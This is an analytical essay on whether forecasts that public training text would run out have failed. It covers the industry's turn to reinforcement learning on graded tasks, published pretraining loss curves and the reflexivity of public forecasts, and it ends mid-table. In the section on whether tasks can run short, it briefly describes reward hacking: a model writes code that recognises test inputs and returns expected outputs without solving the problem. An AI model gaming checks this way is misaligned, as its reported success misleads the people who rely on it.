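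Nobody has to write a worked solution. If a model makes 16 attempts at a 200-token problem and each attempt runs to 10,000 tokens, 200 tokens of human writing yield 160,000 tokens of training material. However, the model learns very little from each token. As with checked synthetic solutions, the verdict on an attempt adds at most one bit, which here is spread over 10,000 tokens. A loss of 0.9 nats per token on human-written code equals about 1.3 bits per token, or 13,000 bits over 10,000 tokens, although much of that is noise the model can't learn from.

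If all 16 attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. Reinforcement learning therefore works only on problems that the pretrained model sometimes solves.

### From o1 to 2026

OpenAI increased its pretraining compute about a million-fold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. GPT-4.5 added another factor of ten in early 2025, and OpenAI then quietly retired it. By then the company had changed direction. The best guess in *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is that OpenAI began training its existing models on automatically graded problems around 2023 or 2024, with some fine-tuning on high-quality data.

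The first product of this work was o1, which OpenAI previewed in September 2024. OpenAI reported that, with one attempt at each problem, GPT-4o solved 12 percent of the 2024 AIME, a hard American high school math competition, and o1 solved 74 percent.

OpenAI did not explain how it had trained o1. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model, R1, and described how it had trained the model. DeepSeek made an experimental version, R1-Zero, by taking a model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens and rewarding it for correct answers and for putting them in the right format, without giving it any worked examples. R1-Zero's score on the same competition rose from 15.6 to 71 percent during training. But its output mixed languages and became hard to read, so DeepSeek trained R1 on a few thousand readable solutions before using rewards.

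After that, the scale grew quickly. When OpenAI launched o3 in April 2025, its *Introducing o3 and o4 mini* described a tenfold increase in training compute and in the amount of reasoning at answer time, and reported that more compute improved reinforcement learning much as it had improved pretraining. The tasks changed too. According to OpenAI's system card, o3 could search the web and run Python code while reasoning, so it could practise tasks with many steps instead of only producing an answer. According to a comment in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, xAI said it had used similar amounts of compute for pretraining and reinforcement learning on Grok 4, released that summer.

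Anthropic seems to have felt the effect later. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* compares each company's best models over time and finds that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The blogger suspects that both jumps came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later. The data are sparse, and METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent speed-up to AI helping with the research.

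### What laboratories buy now

An AI agent carries out a task in what developers call an environment. This might be a copy of a company's expenses system, with invented employees and receipts, in which the agent has to find the claims that break the rules. A program then compares the database with the correct result. For programming, the environment can be a piece of software with a known fault and a set of tests that pass only once the agent has fixed the fault. Specialist firms now build and sell these environments.

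Laboratories also buy problems from experts. A chemist might write a question with one numerical answer that can't be looked up. Much professional work has no single right answer, so for those tasks the expert writes grading rules, called rubrics. A lawyer's rubric for a memo could give two points for naming the statute that applies and subtract one for citing an overturned case. Another model then reads each attempt and applies the rules. This allows training on many more kinds of work, but the grade is a model's judgement and can be wrong.

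The sums are much larger than those for text. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Actual spending may have differed, but the amount discussed is more than any laboratory is known to have paid for text licences and at least ten times what Anthropic spent on printed books.

Most revenue figures come from the sellers or people close to them. Surge AI, which supplies expert-written data and grading, took in more than $1 billion in 2024, Reuters reported in July 2025. Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers, bankers and other professionals to write and grade tasks, had revenue running at about $450 million a year in September 2025, according to TechCrunch. The next month Mercor said it was paying its experts more than $1.5 million a day. That is about $550 million a year, so either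 its revenue had risen very quickly or the two figures cover different things.

Yao reports an 18-fold rise in Snorkel AI's revenue for 2026, but the starting revenue is missing, so the figure shows the direction of the market better than its size. Snorkel used to sell software for labelling data and now sells finished datasets. Its customers include drug companies and research institutes as well as AI developers. In one project, specialists at the Memorial Sloan Kettering cancer center replaced a great deal of manual labelling with eight rules for classifying patients' records, which they tested against 3,200 records that experts had labelled by hand. The resulting model identified one type of cancer correctly 93 percent of the time.

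The products of this market don't replace web pages, although Yao presents the market as a response to the exhaustion of public text. Mercor said its experts earned more than $85 an hour on average, so $1.5 million a day buys at most about 17,600 hours of work. If a good problem took ten hours to write and check, a year's work would produce some 640,000 problems. At 200 tokens each, they would contain as much text as a thousand books, at roughly a hundred times the price per token of the HarperCollins licence. Laboratories pay that much for the answer key and the grading rules, which the web mostly lacked.

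### GPT-4o and o3

A comparison Kaplan published in December 2026 shows how much progress training on tasks can produce without better pretraining. GPT-4o and o3 have almost equal pretraining losses, but GPT-4o scores 127 and o3 scores 149. Faisal (2026) points out in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that these scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. Epoch AI's own scores for the two models are a little closer together.

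| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's version of the index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 | 137.2 |

The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. On Epoch AI's version, OpenAI's o3 scores about 18 points higher than GPT-4o, which was released 11 months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that models without reasoning training gained 6 points a year, so they would have taken three years to improve that much. With reasoning models, the best score rose by 14 points a year.

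GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 10 to 12 points lower. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining.

Reinforcement learning probably doesn't account for all 18 points. The o3 model also reasons for much longer before it answers and can use tools, although it had to learn to do both well. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) notes that heavier reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more compute at answer time all arrived within a few months, which makes their effects hard to separate.

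The gains are also narrower than a single number can show. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, which rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. Progress had not sped up on the fourth, WeirdML, which asks models to write code for unusual machine-learning problems in five attempts and without outside tools. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little data to rule out a change, but the pattern is what one would expect if models improve most at the kinds of task they practise.

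### Why the laboratories moved

Some direct evidence suggests that laboratories turned to reinforcement learning because they were running out of text. If so, the exhaustion forecasts described the cause of the largest change in AI training since 2022. In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model was improving less than earlier ones, partly because good text was running short, and that the company had set up a team to deal with the shortage. The following month, in his "peak data" talk, Sutskever named agents, synthetic data and o1-style reasoning as possible ways forward. Soon afterwards, Caputo (2025) wrote in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that pretraining might be reaching its limits and that the major companies were turning to reasoning instead.

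Good text could have been scarce even though the public stock was far from used up. GPT-4.5 used about ten times the compute of GPT-4, or 2 × 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP depending on the estimate for GPT-4. A compute-optimal run of that size needs 26 to 41 trillion tokens. That is only 9 to 14 percent of Epoch AI's estimate of the effective stock, but seven to eleven times the 3.8 trillion tokens that survived the strict filter Li and colleagues used. OpenAI would have had to repeat the best pages well past the point where repetition starts to lose value, or accept worse ones.

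The other explanation is that an additional unit of compute improved models more when used for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. Suppose that pretraining a model takes 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning takes 1. Ten times as much reinforcement learning would take 9 more units, while ten times as much pretraining would take 900 more. On Epoch AI's index, the tenfold step from o1 to o3 gained about 4.5 points, and the tenfold step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 gained about 11. Per unit of compute, reinforcement learning would have been about 40 times as productive. The 100 to 1 split is only an illustration, and both gains include other improvements, but the advantage would be large for any split in which reinforcement learning starts out small.

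That bargain lasts only until a laboratory spends as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, as xAI did for Grok 4. A tenfold increase in either then costs the same, and pretraining gives more points. One would therefore expect laboratories to go back to pretraining, and OpenAI's loss did begin to fall quickly in early 2026. That return would be much harder to explain if the world's text had run short, because nobody had found a large new supply.

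Model size is also evidence against a shortage. A laboratory with plenty of compute and too little text should build larger models and undertrain them. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* reports that leading models of mid-2024, such as GPT-4o, were four to eight times smaller than GPT-4 and performed as well or better, because researchers had found cheaper improvements in the later stages of training. Lower running costs are reason enough to prefer smaller models, but a developer worried about a shortage of text would have been reluctant to build them.

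The same is true of the Claude models released in 2026. According to Faisal, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of them, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training. A compute-optimal run of that size needs about 18 trillion tokens, or 6 percent of the effective stock.

A more mundane explanation is that OpenAI tried to scale up pretraining and failed. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, treats it as common knowledge that the company had trouble doing so for two years, and thinks its models improved suddenly in early 2026 because it fixed the problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. gw isn't certain, but if this account is right, OpenAI used reinforcement learning partly because it could make that work in the meantime.

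These accounts overlap, since a shortage of good text is one reason additional pretraining compute becomes less valuable. But OpenAI had probably begun its reasoning work before the disappointing results of 2024, and in 2020 Amodei had considered adding reinforcement learning to improve efficiency. Laboratories would most likely have moved to training on tasks even with unlimited text, though a shortage of the best text may have made them do it sooner and on a larger scale.

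### Can tasks run short?

Tasks can run out too, though for different reasons than text. A model learns from a task only if some of its attempts succeed and others fail. The table shows how often a group of 16 attempts contains both successes and failures, depending on how likely each attempt is to succeed.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Groups of 16 with both successes and failures |
|---|---|
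| 0.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 50% | nearly 100% |
| 90% | 81% |
| 99% | 15% |

As a model improves, it eventually solves each task nearly every time and gains nothing from further practice on it. A laboratory therefore has to keep replacing its tasks with harder ones, which usually take longer. If an attempt takes a million tokens and one in a thousand succeeds, the laboratory generates about a billion tokens for each success, so compute may run out before the tasks do.

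In mathematics and programming, machines can make new tasks for as long as there is compute. For example, a program can delete a function from existing software and keep the tests, which then check a model's attempt to rewrite it. In medicine or law, a person has to write the problem and the rubric, and must know more about at least that problem than the model does. Fewer people do as the models improve, and their time gets more expensive.

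Weak checkers waste tasks as well. A model rewarded for passing tests can write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs without solving the problem, and training reinforces this as strongly as a real solution. More capable models find more such loopholes, so a checker that was good enough for one generation of models may spoil the training of the next.

Nobody could calculate an exhaustion date for tasks as Epoch AI did for text, because people and programs keep producing new tasks and there is no fixed stock to count. A shortage would show up as higher prices or slower progress in the fields where results are hardest to check.

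Tasks also can't supply most of what a model knows. Raschka says that pretraining gives a model knowledge and later training lets it use that knowledge. Better pretraining can also make a useless task useful. If a stronger pretrained model solves a problem once in ten attempts where its predecessor solved it once in a thousand, the share of groups of attempts that teach it something rises from 2 to 81 percent.

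## Did the forecasts fail?

Epoch AI's 2024 forecast cannot have failed as a whole yet, because its median date is still more than a year away. But it combines several claims, and some have much better evidence than others. The first two are that training sets grow by a factor of about 2.4 each year and that the usable stock of public text is about 300 trillion tokens. The others are that the largest training set will match that stock around 2028, or earlier if developers overtrain, and that a lack of text may then slow further scaling.

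All of these claims except the one about the size of the stock assume that developers carry on as they did before 2024. If they do, a claim is right or wrong depending on whether the predicted result follows, but if they change course, the claim remains untested.

### The date that has passed

Epoch AI forecast in 2022 that high-quality text would run out in 2024, and estimated the stock at 9 trillion words, or about 11 trillion tokens. In March 2024 Databricks released DBRX, trained on 12 trillion tokens, and in April Meta released Llama 3, trained on 15 trillion. The largest training set therefore exceeded the estimated stock within a few months of the predicted date.

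Good text did not run out, because the first forecast, made in 2022, underestimated the supply. Epoch AI later counted about five times as much as it had estimated that year. The forecast was not wrong about demand in the same way, which if anything grew slightly faster than projected.

### Did training sets keep growing?

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the rate of 2.4 times a year from about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024, with a 95 percent interval of 1.9 to 3.0. Starting from 10 trillion tokens at the beginning of 2024, two years of growth at that rate gives 58 trillion, with a range of 35 to 91 trillion across the interval. Starting from Llama 3's 15 trillion instead gives 86 trillion by the spring of 2026.

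The table compares the trend, starting from 10 trillion, with the totals that some developers have disclosed.

| Model | Released | Disclosed tokens | Trend at that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 15 trillion | 13 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 14.8 trillion | 23 trillion |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | April 2025 | 36 trillion | 31 trillion |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | April 2025 | about 40 trillion | 31 trillion |
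| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | July 2025 | 15.5 trillion | 38 trillion |
| Trinity Large (Arcee) | early 2026 | 17 trillion | about 60 trillion |

The trend describes the largest training sets, so the smaller ones don't contradict it. In April 2025 the largest disclosed sets were slightly above the trend. But the forecast concerned human text, and these totals include other material. Meta trained Scout on images and video as well as text, and Alibaba's total includes trillions of tokens generated by its own models. Human text alone had probably begun to fall behind the trend by then.

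Very little evidence is available for 2026. Trinity Large is far below the trend, but Arcee is a small company, and about 40 percent of the model's training mixture was synthetic. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the size of their training sets.

Anthropic can be checked indirectly, because Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of its 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. A compute-optimal run of that size takes 18 trillion tokens. To reach the trend's 58 trillion, Anthropic would have to use ten times the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter, as Meta did with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. To reach 86 trillion, it would have to use about 22 times that number. Both are possible, so the leading laboratories may still be on the trend or may have fallen well behind it.

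### How large is the stock?

The figure of 300 trillion tokens is an estimate of the existing stock of text, and nobody has come close enough to using it all to test the estimate. Villalobos and colleagues were 95 percent certain that developers could train on between 10 and 40 percent of deduplicated web text without much loss of performance. Many developers keep far less. The filter behind DCLM-Baseline kept 3.8 trillion of 240 trillion tokens, or 1.6 percent. Keeping the same share of the indexed web's 510 trillion raw tokens would leave about 8 trillion. If developers can usefully train on each token two to five times, the effective stock is between 16 and 40 trillion tokens, a size the largest training sets of 2025 had already reached.

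When people inside the laboratories spoke of running out of data, they may have meant the few percent of text that a strict filter accepts, while outsiders counted hundreds of trillions of tokens. Mohri and colleagues found that larger models seem to do better with looser filters, so the stock of usable text would grow as training runs do. An estimate that depends this much on the user's filter and compute budget is hard to call right or wrong.

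The 2024 paper also counts tokens inconsistently, which affects the projected date. Villalobos and colleagues measured past training sets by their distinct tokens and explicitly excluded repeated passes, but they included repeated passes in the effective stock. Half of their projection therefore compares distinct tokens in training sets with a stock that includes repeated passes. If both counted only distinct text, the stock would be 60 to 150 trillion tokens, and the historical trend would reach it in 2026 or 2027. The other half of the projection, which starts from compute, does not have this problem because the scaling formula includes every token a model processes.

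### How close is the crossing?

Patel and Han state that frontier models are "up to 100x overtrained", which lets developers use smaller models that take less compute to run, both for customers and during reinforcement learning. They mention the figure in passing, without a source. Under the 2024 forecast, hundredfold overtraining would have exhausted the stock of training data in 2025.

A model overtrained a hundredfold needs about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to use 400 trillion tokens. GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, used between 2 × 10²⁶ and 5 × 10²⁶, so there has been a run of roughly the required size. But if GPT-4.5 had been overtrained that much, it would have had at most about 200 billion parameters, hardly more than GPT-3. OpenAI described it as its largest model, so the company evidently used the compute to train a big model rather than to train on all the text on the web.

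Part of the confusion may come from how people count parameters in mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Its 14.8 trillion training tokens come to 22 per parameter if all parameters are counted, which is about compute-optimal, and 400 if only the active ones are counted, which is twentyfold overtraining. The formula for training compute uses the active count. Extreme overtraining also need not take much text, since the smallest Llama 3 model was overtrained nearly a hundredfold.

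The next table is based on a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP at the end of 2026 and an effective stock that has grown by 7 percent a year to about 365 trillion tokens. The last column is based on text use growing by a factor of 2.4 each year from then on.

| Overtraining | Tokens used | Share of the stock | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 18 trillion | 5% | 2030 |
| fivefold | 41 trillion | 11% | 2029 |
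| tenfold | 58 trillion | 16% | 2029 |
| hundredfold | 183 trillion | 50% | 2027 |

All four dates fall inside Epoch AI's interval of 2026 to 2032, even though the amounts of text differ tenfold. Slower growth in training sets would push the crossing past 2032. From Scout's 40 trillion tokens in April 2025, training sets would need to grow by about 40 percent a year to catch up with the stock by the end of 2032. The historical rate is 140 percent, but a laboratory that put most of its new compute into reinforcement learning could easily fall below 40 percent.

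The forecast gave an 80 percent chance that training data would run out between 2026 and 2032. If the other 20 percent was split evenly between earlier and later dates, the chance of exhaustion before 2026 was 10 percent, and no disclosed training set came anywhere near using up the data by then. Ruling out the earlier dates raises the forecast's probability for 2026 to 2032 to about 89 percent, provided that the old trends still apply.

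### Two records of pretraining loss

The best evidence for the claim that scaling slows is the loss figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026. OpenAI's record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all scored on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's code. Pachocki released it on November 22, although it shows competitors where the company stands, because he wants laboratories to agree on limits based on loss.

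The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, then stayed nearly flat until GPT-5.2. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-4.5 scored about as well as the much later GPT-5.5. The loss began to fall steadily with GPT-5.3. It was far lower by GPT-6.2, and lower still for an unreleased internal model.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the data, joined at February 2026, and left out the internal model. The lines fall by 0.022 a year before the join and 0.156 a year after it, so a year's progress at the old rate now takes about seven weeks. The first line makes the early years look steadier than they were. It falls by about 0.07 over a little more than three years, but the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was roughly that large by itself, so there was hardly any decline during the rest of that period.

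METR estimates the speed-up, the ratio between the two slopes, at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news summary. With so few models since February, adding or removing one could change the estimate considerably.

Anthropic followed on December 4, when Kaplan published its loss curve. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

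The two curves don't show which company predicts text better, because the companies scored their models on different text, and some text is much easier to predict. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from Magic, a company that builds coding models, shows how large the effect is. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.202 on private code, 0.404 on recent research papers and 0.678 on worked solutions to mathematics problems. The choice of text can even change how models rank. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra was slightly behind DeepSeek's model on the code and well ahead of it on the mathematics.

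Magic measured these scores in bits per byte of text because loss per token also depends on the tokenizer. A tokenizer that packs more text into each token makes each prediction harder, so the loss per token rises even if the model is just as good. The shape of each company's curve is still informative, as long as the company kept its sample and method fixed.

### Why OpenAI's loss stayed flat

A shortage of text is the explanation that bears most directly on the forecasts, and OpenAI's staff have supported it. Members of the GPT-4.5 team said publicly that they were "no longer compute constrained" on the best models they could produce, and that they expected the next gains to come from using data more efficiently, 10 or 20 percent at a time. Their account is credible because they had just trained the model. *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, a summary by Weights & Biases, which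 sells tools for tracking training runs, concludes that high-quality data had become the main limit.

A shortage of text doesn't quite explain the size of the disappointment, though. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, ten times the compute removes about 30 percent of the loss above the floor (the lowest loss any model could reach) if both the model and the text grow, and about 25 percent if only the model grows. GPT-4.5 used roughly ten times the compute of GPT-4. The floor on OpenAI's sample must be below 0.76, because a later model reached that score, so GPT-4 was at least 0.15 above it. GPT-4.5's loss should therefore have fallen by at least 0.045 with enough text and by nearly 0.04 with none added. It fell by about 0.03, and the shortfall would be much larger if the floor were lower.

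Something besides the amount of text probably went wrong with GPT-4.5, because it did worse than a model that merely lacked new text should have done. The calculation applies a formula from small models and web text far beyond those conditions, and it would fail if GPT-4 had already been short of text. It also ignores two years of better methods, which should have improved GPT-4.5's result further.

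Greg Brockman described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. That fits gw's account of two years of failed attempts to scale up pretraining.

Anthropic's loss curve is the best evidence that the trouble was OpenAI's own. Both companies could train on the same public web, so an industry-wide shortage should have flattened both curves at about the same time, but Anthropic's loss kept falling. Nostalgebraist also observed that the two companies' capability scores began rising faster about a year apart. These differences in timing suggest that the causes were decisions and mistakes inside each company rather than a shared supply of data.

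OpenAI also had cheaper ways to improve its products. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a score of about 152 for GPT-5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 24 points more than GPT-4o. Pretraining loss changed little between the two models. Pretraining still made some progress that the flat loss curve doesn't show. If models like GPT-4o were several times smaller than GPT-4 and predicted text about as well, OpenAI had become better at pretraining and was using the improvement to cut costs.

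Some of the flatness may come from the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase raises the possibility that OpenAI did not correct for its change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokens held 5 percent more code on average, a loss of 0.91 per new token would be equivalent to 0.87 per old one. The chart would not show this improvement of 0.04, which is about half the drop in loss from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact, and OpenAI concedes that the sample is small.

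The most likely explanation for most of the flat years is that large runs failed or were postponed and laboratories deliberately turned to smaller models and reinforcement learning. A shortage of the best text probably made large runs less rewarding. A shortage of public text in Epoch AI's sense is the least likely cause, since a run of GPT-4.5's size needed at most about 14 percent of the effective stock.

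### Why it fell in 2026

If a text shortage had stopped pretraining, it would not have ended by itself, so the fall after February 2026 is further evidence against one. The fall does not show what OpenAI changed.

More compute could account for much of the fall. The forum post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* predicted that training compute would keep growing into 2026, when gigawatt data centers serving a single AI company, such as the one for OpenAI at Abilene, Texas, would be complete. The compute needed for the fall depends on the floor, which is unknown. Going from 0.90 to 0.76 through compute alone takes about 16 times as much if the floor is 0.5, and nearly 60 times as much if it is 0.6. At fourfold growth a year, compute grows 16-fold in two years and 64-fold in three. A laboratory that had not put its growing compute into pretraining since 2023, and then did so all at once,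 could produce a fall of this size.

Such a run would also need four to eight times as much text as GPT-4, which was trained on an estimated 13 trillion tokens. That is 50 to 100 trillion tokens, close to the forecast's trend for 2026. If compute was the main cause, then OpenAI found that much text, and the growth of training sets may have resumed without being made public.

Better methods would lower the loss without more text. Magic reports matching the loss of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute, through tens of changes to model design, training procedure and data. At a fixed ratio of text to model size, a fiftieth of the compute means about a seventh of the text. These are the company's own figures, though it had another firm check the scores of the rival models. If a small company can find gains that large, two years of accumulated research at OpenAI could plausibly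 produce a sudden drop in loss too.

gw combines both causes. The bend in the curve coincides with Spud, and the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 left time for another large run, since outsiders usually estimate that the biggest runs take three to four months. gw presents this as the explanation that others have to beat rather than as established fact.

AI systems may also have sped up the research, as METR concluded about Anthropic. Pachocki seems to expect most of that speedup to come later. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), he wrote that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

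The measurement could exaggerate the fall, but it is unlikely to have created it. A change of tokenizer alone would produce a drop from 0.90 to 0.76 only if the new tokens held about 16 percent less code than the old ones. The choice of sample is more likely to have exaggerated the fall. Raschka expects some of the gains in pretraining to come from dull work such as deciding how much code to put in the training mix, and a model trained on more code will do better on a sample of code. Newer models also have an advantage if the sample uses programming libraries that older models never saw. Anthropic's faster decline on different text suggests that at least part of the acceleration is real.

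Capability scores show no matching break. On December 5 three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed a reason in a research note that Techkoll summarizes. A model's test results depend on how well it predicts text and how well it uses the tokens it generates while working on a problem, and the balance between the two has varied across OpenAI's models over time. If this explanation is right, better use of generated tokens could have raised scores while loss stood still, and better prediction could have kept scores rising at a similar rate since then. METR describes such notes as unfinished work that has had less review than its reports.

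### Scoring the claims

Villalobos and colleagues also predicted in 2024 that developers would probably adopt other sources of data before the text ran out. Developers did, using synthetic text and above all practice tasks. The same researchers called data selection unpromising because its gains tended to be modest. Patel and Han attribute a 12.0-fold saving in compute to better text, which is evidence against that view, but weaker evidence than it seems. Under the square-root rule, the saving corresponds to needing about 3.5 times less text, over six years in which the trend would have enlarged training sets nearly 200-fold. The figure also comes from very small models.

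| Claim | Verdict in December 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text runs out in 2024 | wrong | the stock was about five times larger |
| Training sets grow 2.4 times a year | right until early 2025, open since | leading laboratories don't disclose sizes |
| The effective stock is about 300 trillion tokens | open | it depends on the filter and the size of the run |
| The largest set matches the stock around 2028 | open until 2032 | the known sets are a small part of the stock |
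| Hundredfold overtraining exhausts it by 2025 | never tested | the largest runs were not overtrained that much |
| Scaling then slows for lack of text | open, and may never be tested | no run is known to have reached the stock |
| Developers adopt other sources of data first | right | synthetic text and reinforcement learning |
| Gains from selecting data are modest | probably wrong | large gains in small models |

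If developers stopped enlarging their training text, the verdict on scaling would change to "never tested", because the forecast describes what happens if they continue. Time alone won't show whether the forecast date was right either. If laboratories keep the size of their training sets secret, one of them could use the whole effective stock of text in 2028 without anyone outside knowing.

### The missing comparison

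It is unclear whether synthetic data and reinforcement learning made the forecast fail. They did so only if training sets stopped growing because of the laboratories' responses. It is uncertain whether the growth stopped, and nobody can observe whether the responses caused it, because that requires knowing how much text the laboratories would have used in 2026 without these alternatives.

The historical trend is a poor substitute for that knowledge. Training sets might have grown more slowly for reasons unrelated to scarcity, such as the cost of running large models or OpenAI's failed runs. If OpenAI did use less text in 2025 than the trend implied, outsiders could not tell whether the cause was a technical fault or a substitute for text.

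Some responses may have brought exhaustion closer. Patel and Han point out that reinforcement learning requires a model to generate enormous numbers of tokens, which makes a small, heavily overtrained model more attractive. Training such a model uses more text for the same compute. A laboratory that turned to reinforcement learning to escape a shortage of text could therefore use up its text faster.

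The measured effects put a rough limit on how far the responses could have moved the date by enlarging the supply. Rewriting good pages adds five to eight months. Loosening the filter, or rewriting the pages it discards, adds at most two and a half years, and the two overlap. Scanned books add days. Together they might move the median from 2028 to about 2031, which is still inside the original interval. Only a large drop in demand for text, which depends on how the laboratories use their compute, could push the date past 2032.

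Comparisons between developers come closest to an experiment. German and Chinese developers who rely on text in their own languages reached a real limit early, and their responses show some of the effects of scarcity. But they could also borrow English text and the output of models trained on it, an option that a laboratory that had used up the whole public web would not have. Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic is no more informative, because both adopted synthetic data and reinforcement learning. No frontier developer simply kept adding text, so there are no results to show what that would have achieved.

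## How a published forecast can undo itself

A laboratory that reads a forecast of when training data will run out can respond by using text more slowly, so publishing the forecast may make it wrong. Sociologists and economists have studied such effects, which they call reflexivity, since the 1920s. They have asked whether a published forecast can be correct if the people it describes will read it, and how to tell whether a forecast failed because people reacted to it.

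### Prophecies that change behavior

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) tells a parable about a sound bank in 1932. Depositors hear a rumor that it is insolvent and line up to withdraw their money. The rumor then comes true, because a bank lends out most of what it takes in and can't pay everyone at once. Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. He thought this happened only in human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit.

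A footnote in the same essay describes the opposite case, a prophecy that changes people's behavior so much that it fails to come true. Merton called this the "suicidal prophecy". Unlike the rumor about the bank, a self-defeating forecast can be correct when the forecaster makes it. For example, a forecast that training data will run out in 2028 might be exactly right if nobody read it.

Whether a published forecast undoes or fulfils itself depends on how people respond to what they expect others to do. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect of others, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers who avoid a road because they hear it will be jammed are hermits, and they can make the forecast wrong. Depositors in a bank run are trackers. A laboratory resembles a hermit if it looks for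 alternatives to text because it expects its rivals to need more and more of it. Website owners who block crawlers because other sites have done so are trackers.

A run on text would differ from a run on a bank, however, because training on a web page does not use it up, whereas each withdrawal leaves less money for other depositors. Laboratories that rushed to collect text could therefore cause a shortage only indirectly, by provoking the text's owners to block access.

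### When a public forecast can still be right

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it fail. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces the debate that followed. Two 1954 papers answered Morgenstern. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, considered a market in which suppliers hear a price forecast and adjust their plans, and Herbert Simon considered voters who see an election poll.

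Both papers rest on the same idea. A forecaster who knows how people will react should look for a number that will come true after everyone has heard it and reacted, rather than publish what would happen if nobody heard the forecast. Mathematicians call a number that comes true in this way a fixed point.

In symbols, let P be the published forecast and R(P) the outcome that follows from publishing it. A correct public forecast P* satisfies

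R(P*) = P*

Such a number exists if R is continuous and bounded, meaning that small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the outcome and that the outcome stays within fixed limits. Suppose the outcome always lies between 0 and 10. If the forecaster publishes 0, the outcome can't be lower than the forecast, and if the forecaster publishes 10, it can't be higher. Because the outcome changes without jumps, it must equal the forecast at some point from 0 to 10. The 1954 papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this argument to several quantities at once.

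The proof shows that a correct forecast exists, but it may still be hard to find. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster must know the whole of R, including how far people will believe the forecast, and that each degree of belief gives a different correct number. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

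### A model of the exhaustion date

The hand calculation behind the 2028 date can serve as an example. It starts in early 2024 and gives 4.2 years until the largest training set equals the effective stock. Suppose that publishing a forecast of p years makes laboratories cut the growth rate of their text use by a share r(p). The time to exhaustion is inversely proportional to the growth rate, so the outcome is

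R(p) = 4.2 / (1 − r(p))

Suppose also that a nearer date causes a larger cut:

r(p) = 0.5 if p is below 5

r(p) = 1 − p/10 if p is between 5 and 10

This response is invented for illustration. Nobody has measured how laboratories react to exhaustion dates, and they may hardly react at all.

| Published forecast (years) | Cut in growth | Actual outcome (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 50% | 8.4 |
| 5.0 | 50% | 8.4 |
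| 6.0 | 40% | 7.0 |
| 6.5 | 35% | 6.5 |
| 7.0 | 30% | 6.0 |
| 8.4 | 16% | 5.0 |
| 10.0 | none | 4.2 |

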